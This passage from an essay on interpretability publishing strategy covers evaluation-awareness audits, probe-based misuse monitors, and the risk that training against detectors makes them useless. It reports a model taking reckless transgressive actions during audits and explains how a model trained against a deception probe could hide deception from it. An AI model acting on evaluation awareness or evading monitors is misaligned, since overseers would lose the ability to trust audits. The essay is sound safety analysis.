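Anthropic has continued these audits with newer models. It reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and that the model's internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being evaluated to a choice it made. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

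These figures come from the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The criticism seems fair, especially because the Sonnet 4.5 audit had tried to estimate this. A higher score could mean that the model behaves worse outside tests, or only that it dismisses more scenarios as artificial. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company combines interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its conclusions.

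### Probes that monitor deployed models

Probes have had a more routine use in screening conversations for misuse. A company can have a second language model check every request, but this may double its costs if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs almost nothing to run because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The error score below combines false alarms and missed attacks, with the heaviest penalty for flagging ordinary requests.

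| Classifier | Error score | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It performed nearly as well as the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, though it missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash.

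The best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8%. Its error was lower than that of either one alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design from Anthropic, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

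The system used over 40 times less compute than a single large classifier. Only part of that reduction came from interpretability. A two-stage design without probes had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and adding the probes cut it by roughly another factor of eight. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and external classifiers detect partly different signals, so combining them can be more robust than using either alone.

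In both systems, the main benefit of looking inside the model was that monitoring cost less. This helps safety because a company is more likely to check all of its traffic if checking is cheap. But the monitors look for dangerous users, not a dangerous model, and the harmful content is mostly in the text, where another model could read it. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a probe could find a model's hidden goal.

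### Where simpler methods did as well

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *AxBench* had also found that linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders on its detection task.

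These results count against one expensive tool, but not against white-box methods in general, since the method that did best was also white-box. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders for discovery, as researchers did in the Sonnet 4.5 audit to find out what had changed in the model. Anthropic kept using autoencoders, and *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview audit, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Even in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, however, the researchers already knew from the model's writing that evaluation awareness was increasing. And in longer audit conversations, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour when the researchers steered against them, and one of the two was a simple sentence-pair direction.

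DeepMind's team announced a broader change in December 2025, called pragmatic interpretability. Its members would start from a concrete safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first, even if it didn't involve interpretability. Completely reverse-engineering models would no longer be their main aim. The Gemini probes fit this approach well. The approach's weakness is that success on the substitute task may not carry over to the real problem.

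Probes don't always beat simple black-box methods either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for hallucinations with the model's own output confidence. In models with more than 410 million parameters, output confidence was as good or better. Steering did not correct the hallucinations in any of the seven models. The probe's remaining use was to flag likely hallucinations before the model had written anything. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a probe ranked vulnerable code above its repaired version 61% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It clearly beat simple prompts, but its lead over the best prompting method was narrow and not always statistically significant.

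Barez and colleagues centred their November 2026 survey on whether understanding models makes them safer. They argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But they think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with those failures. They also discuss how interpretability could make matters worse. A partial explanation may create false confidence, a method may fail in deployment, attackers may exploit published research, and the work takes money and people that could have gone to other safety research.

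On balance, the evidence up to late 2026 supports a more favourable judgement than Potts's, but a limited one. Interpretability has made misuse monitoring much cheaper and given auditors useful leads, but in none of these cases has it established that a frontier model is safe.

### Interpretability as a test set

The benefit formula assumes that engineers' use of a result doesn't reduce its value to safety researchers. But if engineers train a model on a detector's output, the detector can become less useful to those researchers.

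Suppose engineers train a model with a penalty whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by representing deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Training rewards both equally, so if the probe detects no deception afterwards, that result no longer shows which of the two happened.

Some invented numbers show what an auditor would lose if models learned to evade the probe. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive, and the probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A model that it doesn't flag then has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. If training has taught deceptive models to evade the probe, so that it flags only 10% of them, that chance is 9.5%.

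Amodei suggests that developers treat interpretability as a test set, which in machine learning is data kept out of training so that engineers can measure performance fairly. Developers would train models with ordinary alignment methods and use interpretability as an independent check on whether those methods worked. Developers of important production models should therefore be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits, and should avoid using the check too often during one training run. A team that keeps changing its training until a model passes the check will gradually select for models that pass it, although Amodei expects this to make the check unreliable much more slowly than direct training would.

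The second rule is hard to follow strictly. If audits never influence training, auditors can only approve or reject a model, and much of the value in the Opus 4.6 case came from tracing a fault back to the training data.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools during training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which engineers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. Goodfire instead proposes intentional design, which means examining what a model would learn from each example and choosing which parts to keep.

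Goodfire gives the example of training a model on texts that solve maths problems in pirate speech. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the training update into labelled parts, some for maths and some for pirate speech. An engineer, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the maths parts and discard the pirate-speech parts.

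Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says it has other algorithms that do work, and it calls the principle behind them "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates training updates). It admits that its current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours.

Critics in the AI safety community call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", because a model under enough pressure may keep the bad behaviour and lose only the visible signs of it. Choosing which parts of a training update to apply, instead of penalising whatever a detector finds, might avoid this problem, but nobody has yet shown that it does so at scale. Goodfire's best-documented experiment doesn't settle the question, because it used a detector's output as a reward.

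### The hallucination experiment

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to make the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 hallucinate less. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answered questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. One probe located factual claims in the answers, and another estimated whether each claim was false.
2. When the second probe raised an alarm, the model had to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
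3. Two further probes scored the retraction or correction. They used the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn higher scores. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and on topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. Using it directly as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800.

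The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from the corrections themselves, with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts at each one. The original model, with the probes marking where it should reconsider, reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so roughly half of the full reduction was possible without training on the probes.

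The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not just become more cautious. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so a consistent error by Gemini could have affected both. The researchers checked a sample of the judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

For auditors, the more important finding is that the probes still worked after training. On the trained model's activations, 85% to 88% of the alarm probe's flags were correct, and it caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations. But this probe did not supply the reward, so training had put little pressure on the model to evade it. The scoring probes, which did supply the reward, are a better test. They selected the best of 32 corrections essentially as well from the trained model's activations as from the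 frozen copy's, although the researchers checked this on only one training run.

The frozen copy probably explains much of this. The model in training can change the copy's activations only through the text it writes, so rearranging its own internal representations doesn't directly help it fool the probes. It could still learn to write false text that fools them. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes in this case, but they consider it plausible that more training would change that.

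The same safeguard makes the method less suitable for detecting hidden goals. A frozen copy processes only the text, so if a model acquires a goal during training and writes nothing that reveals it, there is no reason to expect the copy's activations to reveal it. To detect such a goal, engineers would have to use the activations of the model they are training, where the risk of evasion is greatest.

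### Training with some tools and testing with others

Goodfire recognises the conflict with Amodei's proposal and suggests dividing the tools. Developers could use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and reserve those that need more for a thorough examination before release. The reserved tools might include language models that answer questions about activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period.

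This would work best if the two groups of tools failed in different ways. Goodfire concedes that they may not, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. A model that learned to hide something from one of them might hide it from several. The company says all such solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before they are used in frontier training, which agrees with what its staff said in the *Don't Fight Backprop* interview.

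The division also depends on engineers' restraint, because an engineer who can run a published testing tool can also train on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. The release helps anyone who wants a new training signal as much as it helps outside auditors who could not have built the tool. Publishers can limit the risk of such training by choosing who receives a detector.

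The usefulness comparison needs one more term to account for this. Let d be the share of the safety benefit that is lost because developers train on the detector. The rule becomes: publish if

λ × U(safety) × (1 − d) > U(engineering)

In the invented example, U(safety) was 24 researcher-months and U(engineering) was 12. The decision changes once d exceeds 0.5 if λ = 1, but only once d exceeds 0.99 if λ = 50.

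For a result such as an account of induction heads, d is close to zero because the account gives engineers no score to train on. For a deception detector, d could be greater than 1. An auditor who doesn't know that a developer trained on the detector may trust a clean result that means almost nothing, and approve a model that more cautious testing would have stopped. Auditors therefore need to know which detectors a developer used in training before they rely on any of them.

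## Estimating the comparison before publication

A team that is about to publish has to estimate eight inputs to the usefulness comparison, four for each group, before anyone else has used the result. It can't measure most of them, but it can estimate them in a fixed order and write them down, so that people who disagree can see which number they disagree about:

1. Classify the result, to decide how much effort the estimate deserves.
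2. Name the most plausible use by safety researchers and the most plausible use by engineers.
3. Estimate each input as a range.
4. Ask someone from each group to check the ranges.
5. Record the forecast and a date for returning to it.

Many teams can stop after the first step. Hobbhahn and Chan think a newcomer's first project, especially one without a mentor, is very unlikely to do much harm.

### Sorting results by type

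Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest results because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Detection methods, such as probes, seem less risky to them. They consider the risk very low for projects that add evidence to an earlier finding, such as a paper reporting another circuit. They present this ranking as an intuition and don't base it on a count of cases.

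It fits one example of each type fairly well. The account of induction heads was a foundational insight, and engineers drew on it when they designed H3 and Mamba. The misuse probes in Gemini are a detection method, and their main documented benefit has been cheaper monitoring. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John mostly influenced other interpretability researchers. Orgad and colleagues list it among studies that helped later work on circuits but recommended no particular action.

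The probe example also shows a harm that the ranking leaves out. Engineers can train a model against a published detector, which makes the detector less useful to auditors. Publishing a detection method can therefore set back safety work even if the method never makes a model more capable.

These examples are easy to classify now because their effects are known. In 2022, someone could have classified induction heads as just another circuit, since they do form one. But Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the heads might explain most in-context learning in models of any size, which was a warning sign. Before publication, a team can ask whether its result applies to many models and whether it explains an ability that engineers want. If both are true, the team should treat the result as foundational, however narrow the experiment was.

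A high rank is a reason to estimate carefully, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish, because Hobbhahn and Chan rank only the risk. The same insight may also be unusually valuable to safety researchers, and it usually will be if Bushnaq is right that the two benefits grow together.

### Naming a use for each group

Orgad and colleagues advise authors to state who could act on a finding, what they could do with it, and how. They count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise. Their advice is meant to make interpretability more useful, but it also helps with publishing decisions. Someone could guess how many auditors would use a result to find the training examples behind a fault, but a claim that it "could inform safety research" is too vague to support an estimate.

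Suppose a team has invented a quick way to trace a model's feature back to the training examples that produced it. Safety researchers could use it to find the data behind a bad behaviour, as Anthropic's researchers had to do when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Engineers could use it to drop examples that teach the model little, making training cheaper.

A result may help engineers in mundane ways. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* gives the example of tools for visualising a training run, which often speed up routine improvements to a model. A team that checks its results only for new architectures would overlook a debugging aid that thousands of engineers might use.

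Some researchers doubt that anyone can name the important uses in advance. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a related case at a workshop in December 2025, in response to the "pragmatic" approach of Google DeepMind's team. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes the glassmakers of Murano, who in 1600 were already doing pragmatic work by grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the Dutch spyglass. He showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through it, and the senators doubled his salary because they saw its military potential. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to leave room for questions such as what belief and meaning are, even when the answers have no obvious use.

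A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The objection makes the story weaker evidence that uses are unpredictable. Galileo could not have predicted the moons, but he could probably have said that his telescope might help settle the dispute about the Earth's place.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's statement of its approach, went further than Bau and thought it nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. Another commenter replied that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of AI's progress, and so had helped create the danger.

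Bau defends curiosity-driven research but doesn't discuss whether to publish it. If anything, his story about Galileo should make researchers more careful about publishing. Galileo built his first telescope within days of hearing about the Dutch one, without ever seeing it, so knowing that something works can be enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. And if people can't foresee the uses of such research, they can't foresee its engineering uses either.

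In interpretability, for example, a 2021 study described a transformer's MLP layers as a key-value memory. Orgad and colleagues say that work of this kind recommended no specific action, but that the idea led others to locate and edit facts inside models. They don't dispute Bau's defence of such research and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. A team that can't think of a use for its finding should therefore widen its ranges for both groups instead of entering zero.

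### Reporting safety and capability scores together

Measurements can replace some of this guesswork when a result changes a model directly. A change that improves a model's score on a safety test may also make the model more capable. Greater capability can make a model safer or more dangerous, so the safety score alone doesn't show whether the total risk fell. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose that researchers report safety and general capability together, and show that the balance between them has improved. As a more cautious approach, they suggest that safety research should avoid raising general capability at all.

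They use anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice unusual inputs, to show why. Among image classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better. A method that improves detection only by improving accuracy therefore makes a model no safer than ordinary progress would have made it. The part of the improvement that goes beyond ordinary progress is roughly

ΔS − b × ΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is the usual gain in safety per point of capability. If b is 0.5, a method that adds 5 points of safety and 4 points of capability has improved safety by 3 points more than expected.

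Prasad and colleagues reported something close to this for their hallucination experiment by giving the model's scores on standard benchmarks alongside the drop in hallucinations. A written answer is easier to give. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed questionnaire with a question about how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. The reply is that the work speeds up AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might, a claim that may be true but that no reader could check.

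Paired scores are also misleading if the safety test is really a capability test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often this happens. Hendrycks and Mazeika were on the team. The team's method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
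2. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

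They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they called any correlation below 40% low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
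| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Is confident only when it is usually right | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity part of WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

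Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

They also conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks have this problem. Their best evidence comes from two measures of calibration. The Brier score, a common one, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the other had only 20.1%, because the Brier score also rewards a model for being accurate. Few people would have guessed this difference from the names. Their other evidence is less direct. They wrote plausible arguments for and against most of the research areas and showed that the arguments did not settle the matter, but they did not ask anyone to predict the correlations beforehand.

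For someone with an interpretability result, *Safetywashing* is mainly useful for choosing a safety test. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their correlations compare existing models, so they can't show what a particular method does to one model, let alone what happens when other people read about the method.

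What other people do after reading a paper matters most when the paper reports a foundational insight. Olsson and colleagues explained how models work but did not propose a better model, so a paired report in 2022 would have shown no capability gain. The gains came later, in models that others designed. Paired scores are therefore informative for a steering method or a training technique, because the authors can test its intended use themselves. If a finding scores zero on capability gain, that shows only that the authors have not built anything with it yet.

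In an online argument about whether the two kinds of progress can be separated, one participant said that they can be separated by measurement and that interpretability had produced almost no capability externalities. Someone replied with Hyena as a counterexample. Any measurement by Olsson and colleagues would have missed Hyena because a different team built it.

### Putting ranges on the inputs

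The remaining inputs have to be estimated, and the estimates are rough, so the team gives them as ranges. For the tracing method, the team might write down the figures below, which are invented for illustration. Each range runs from a third of the central estimate to three times it, and the team thinks there is about a 68% chance that the true value lies inside.

| Input | Safety researchers | Engineers |
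|---|---|---|
| Readers reached (r) | 200 (67–600) | 5,000 (1,700–15,000) |
| Chance that a reader applies it (a) | 0.1 (0.03–0.3) | 0.002 (0.0007–0.006) |
| Counterfactual share (n) | 0.3 (0.1–0.9) | 0.3 (0.1–0.9) |
| Gain per use in researcher-months (g) | 5 (1.7–15) | 2 (0.7–6) |
| Benefit (U) in researcher-months | 30 (3.3–270) | 6 (0.7–54) |

The central estimates favour safety by 5 to 1. To see how far off that figure could be, we can treat each input as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that people misjudge by a factor, such as "three times too high". With a factor of three as the typical error, the logarithm of each input has a standard deviation of ln 3, or about 1.1.

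Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and the variances of those logarithms also add if the errors are independent. With eight inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of √8 × ln 3, or about 3.11. This makes the ratio uncertain by a factor of e^3.11, or about 22, in either direction. (Multiplying all eight factors of 3 would give 6,561, but that assumes every error shifts the ratio in the same direction.) The ratio could easily be 112 to 1 in favour of safety, or more than 4 to 1 against.

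Since ln 5 is about 1.61, a ratio of 5 to 1 is only 0.52 standard deviations above an even split. The chance that safety gains more is therefore about 70%. Knowing one of the eight inputs exactly would not help much, since it would only reduce the factor of 22 to 18.

The 70% also leaves out how large the gains might be. The average of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median, because a few very large values pull it up:

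average = median × e^(s²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of U. With four inputs, s is 2 × ln 3, and the average is about 11 times the median. That gives 335 researcher-months for safety and 67 for engineering, so the ratio is still 5 to 1.

But engineering use is probably harder to predict, because it ranges from a small saving to a new architecture that a whole industry adopts. If the four engineering inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 4 instead of 3, the average engineering benefit rises to 280 researcher-months. The ratio of expected benefits is then only about 1.2 to 1 in favour of safety, although the median is still 5 to 1 and the chance that safety gains more falls only from 70% to 68%. About two-thirds of the expected engineering benefit comes from the top 1% of outcomes.

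The model exaggerates those extremes somewhat, because a lognormal quantity has no upper limit, while the counterfactual share can't exceed 1 and a paper can't reach more engineers than there are. With those limits applied, a team that is less sure about engineering use should still expect more of it on average, even if its best guess stays the same.

How much this matters depends on λ, the value of safety progress relative to capability progress. At λ = 1, the expected balance is 1.2 to 1, which is too close to support a confident decision. At λ = 50, which corresponds to comparing proportional speed-ups, it is 60 to 1 and would still favour publishing even with a large error.

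In practice, the inputs are correlated because some errors affect both groups in the same direction. For instance, if the method turns out to be hard to run, safety researchers and engineers will both use it less, and the ratio will change less than either benefit does. If each input is uncertain by a factor of 3, and the logarithms of matching safety and engineering inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty in the ratio falls from a factor of 22 to a factor of 9. The chance that safety gains more rises to 77%. If the two benefits were strictly proportional, the ratio wouldn't vary at all. Correlation doesn't change the expected benefits, because each depends only on its own group's inputs.

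Correlation within a group has the opposite effect. A method that works surprisingly well for engineers will probably also reach more of them, persuade more of them to try it, and save each of them more time. If the inputs within each group have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and the two groups are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 136 and the chance that safety gains more falls to 63%. If only the engineering inputs are correlated in this way, the expected engineering benefit becomes about 7.5 times the expected safety benefit, with the same central estimates.

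Engineers are more likely to discover an idea themselves if many of them would find it useful, so a high *a* may go with a low *n*, which works in the team's favour.

### Asking people who would use the result

A likely user can check some of these ranges better than the team can. An engineer knows whether colleagues would bother to install the tracing method, and an auditor knows whether an existing tool already does the same job. It's harder to know how far to trust their judgement of a result's overall value.

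*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence about safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. But when researchers reported strong confidence after discussing a proposal, others agreed with them 68% of the time. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further. The final benchmark consists of 92 such pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher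 had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

These figures may understate what experts can do. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. However, Baig and colleagues got the higher figures by removing the difficult pairs, and a team has to judge its own result even when that is difficult. They also measured agreement among researchers, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed. The study covers only half of the comparison, because nobody in it judged how useful the work would be to engineers.

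The reasons for disagreement are more helpful than the totals. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% came from misreading the proposal. A team can correct a misreading quickly, and it can account for a disagreement about facts by widening the range for a or g. Differences in what people value belong in λ, because averaging them into the other inputs would hide them.

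The team should ask at least two people from each group separately, let them discuss their answers, and then record their revised ranges and their confidence. The team can limit what it reveals. For example, an engineer can say whether a tool for tracing features to training data would be useful without learning how it works.

AI models were not yet a good substitute in August 2026. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 matched them 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions. When they answered the same one, it gave too much weight to how well each proposal fitted the question.

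Other tests had similar results. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 experiments based on recent language-processing papers and forecast which would succeed. The forecasts beat a simple base rate, but there was no clear evidence that the models' rankings were better than choosing whichever experiment they had written first. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, though its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

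A small experiment can be more reliable than either kind of adviser. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations with few features. The team improved that score without learning what the improvement was good for. These specialists also made a reasonable prediction about their own tool, that classifiers built on its features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but their tests mostly contradicted it. The team with the tracing method could spend a few days using it to look for a planted fault, and a few more trying to cut training costs with it, before asking anyone for an opinion.

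### Recording the forecast

The record should include the named uses, the ranges and some questions with observable answers. For the tracing method, the team could forecast whether a published audit will use it within two years, and whether a developer will credit it with cheaper training. If the team has thought of an effective engineering use, it should keep that part of the record private. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* asks readers who see how a technique could rapidly advance capabilities to think twice before explaining it in a public post.

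Many of these forecasts will be wrong, partly because a few results have most of the impact. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a team that has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will also go well. If one result in a hundred is dangerous, a team that publishes five has a 95% chance of publishing no dangerous ones. The benefits are also concentrated in a few results. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a breakthrough on superposition, which could greatly improve people's understanding of language models and might also cut the computation transformers need tenfold.

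An early check can also miss uses that take years to appear. A two-year check on the induction-head paper would have missed the large hybrid models, so the team should plan a second check after about five years, which would take little work.

Uses also depend on future discoveries. Mamba, for example, also needed a new algorithm for graphics processors. If a use requires three further advances, each with an independent 30% chance, its chance is under 3%. A forecaster who correctly gives it a low probability will still be surprised in the rare case where all three happen.

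Even with later evidence, nobody can fully determine the counterfactual share, because nobody observes the world in which the team kept its result private. The best substitute is to watch for independent discovery. If another team that had not seen the result publishes the same thing six months later, the original publication probably gave engineers a head start of about six months. Once everyone in the field has read the first paper, no later discovery can be independent.

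*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* says that people deeply involved in the field probably have better-than-noise intuitions about which techniques could lead to new kinds of AI, though it concedes that this is a low bar. One team's record won't show whether its intuitions are better than noise, since a well-calibrated forecast of 70% still fails three times in ten. Records from many teams could show how often engineers apply a new probe, circuit or account of how transformers learn. Those frequencies could replace the intuition behind Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking.

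## Choosing who sees the result, and when

After a team has estimated how useful a result is to safety researchers compared with engineers, it can still change that balance by choosing where to publish, because the outlet determines who reads the result. The hypothetical method described earlier favoured safety by 2 to 1 when 300 safety researchers and 10,000 engineers read about it. A different readership would give a different ratio.

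### The ladder of outlets

Hobbhahn and Chan list four ways to publish, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. Private circulation: the team sends a draft to a small circle of people who are likely to benefit and whom it trusts to keep the draft confidential. Newcomers to the field usually aren't in the circle.
2. A specialist forum, such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum: not every reader cares about alignment, but Hobbhahn and Chan think the proportion is probably higher than at any other public venue.
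3. arXiv, a public archive of research papers: academics rarely count anything less formal as research.
4. A major conference: this brings the most academic credit and the widest, most mixed readership.

They call their advice to share riskier work with a narrower audience, at least at first, "differential publishing".

The table below applies the invented method's benefit per reader to some equally invented readerships. Benefits are in researcher-months.

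| Outlet | Safety readers | Engineers | U(safety) | U(engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private circulation | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.006 |
| Specialist forum | 200 | 1,000 | 16 | 1.2 |
| arXiv | 260 | 4,000 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Conference | 300 | 10,000 | 24 | 12 |

Going from arXiv to a conference adds 3.2 researcher-months of benefit to safety and 7.2 to engineering. At λ = 1 the engineering gain outweighs the safety gain, so the team should stop at arXiv, even though the conference total is still 2 to 1 in favour of safety. At λ = 50 every step to a wider outlet is worth taking. The table probably makes the narrow outlets look better than they are, since engineers who read a specialist forum are likely to be keener than average to apply what they find there.

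A team also can't fully control how far a post spreads. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a forum post can go viral. Nanda's work on grokking, a network's sudden shift from memorising its training examples to solving the general problem, circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it became popular. If the forum post in the example has even a 5% chance of reaching 100,000 engineers, its expected benefit to engineering rises from 1.2 to about 7.1. A team should be wary of posting anything on a forum that it would not want to present at a conference.

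Future AI models may also read published results. Hobbhahn and Chan expect models to browse the internet and understand descriptions of how people test them, and they doubt that any filter would be completely reliable. Barez and colleagues suggest that capable models could respond to published methods by representing information in ways that are harder to inspect. All three public outlets carry this risk.

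### Four forms of release

A team can also choose what to release and when.

| Form | What safety work loses | What engineers are denied | How it can leak or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing directly | Nothing | Nobody can take it back |
| Delayed release | Use of the result during the delay | The same months of use | Another team publishes first, or a draft gets out |
| Findings without tools | Ready-made tools, and an easy way to check the claims | The time it takes to rebuild the tools | Skilled readers rebuild the tools from the description |
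| Sharing within a trusted group | Help from everyone outside the group | The finding and the tools, unless a member is an engineer | A member passes the result on or uses it |

Delaying publication works best when someone has work to finish before the result is public. For example, auditors could run a new deception detector on existing models before developers can train against it.

Releasing findings without tools suits only some results. Withholding code mainly affects less skilled readers, who, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, benefit most from having the code. If Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads but kept their code private, the engineers behind H3 would hardly have been affected, while a small auditing group might have struggled. Withholding trained weights would slow experts down too.

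A team can also withhold parts of a tool it releases. Goodfire did this with Ember, a service that lets customers steer models by their features. To prevent misuse, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, but safety researchers could ask for access to them. Limiting capability gains this way would be harder, because a company can refuse an applicant with a malicious purpose more easily than it can separate safety researchers from engineers, who are often the same people.

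### What waiting buys and what it costs

A team can publish a withheld result later, but it can't undo publication. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advise caution by default. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, gives the same reason for widening access in small steps and reassessing a project at every stage.

Waiting has value only if the team might learn something that changes its mind:

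value of waiting = p × q × L − c × m

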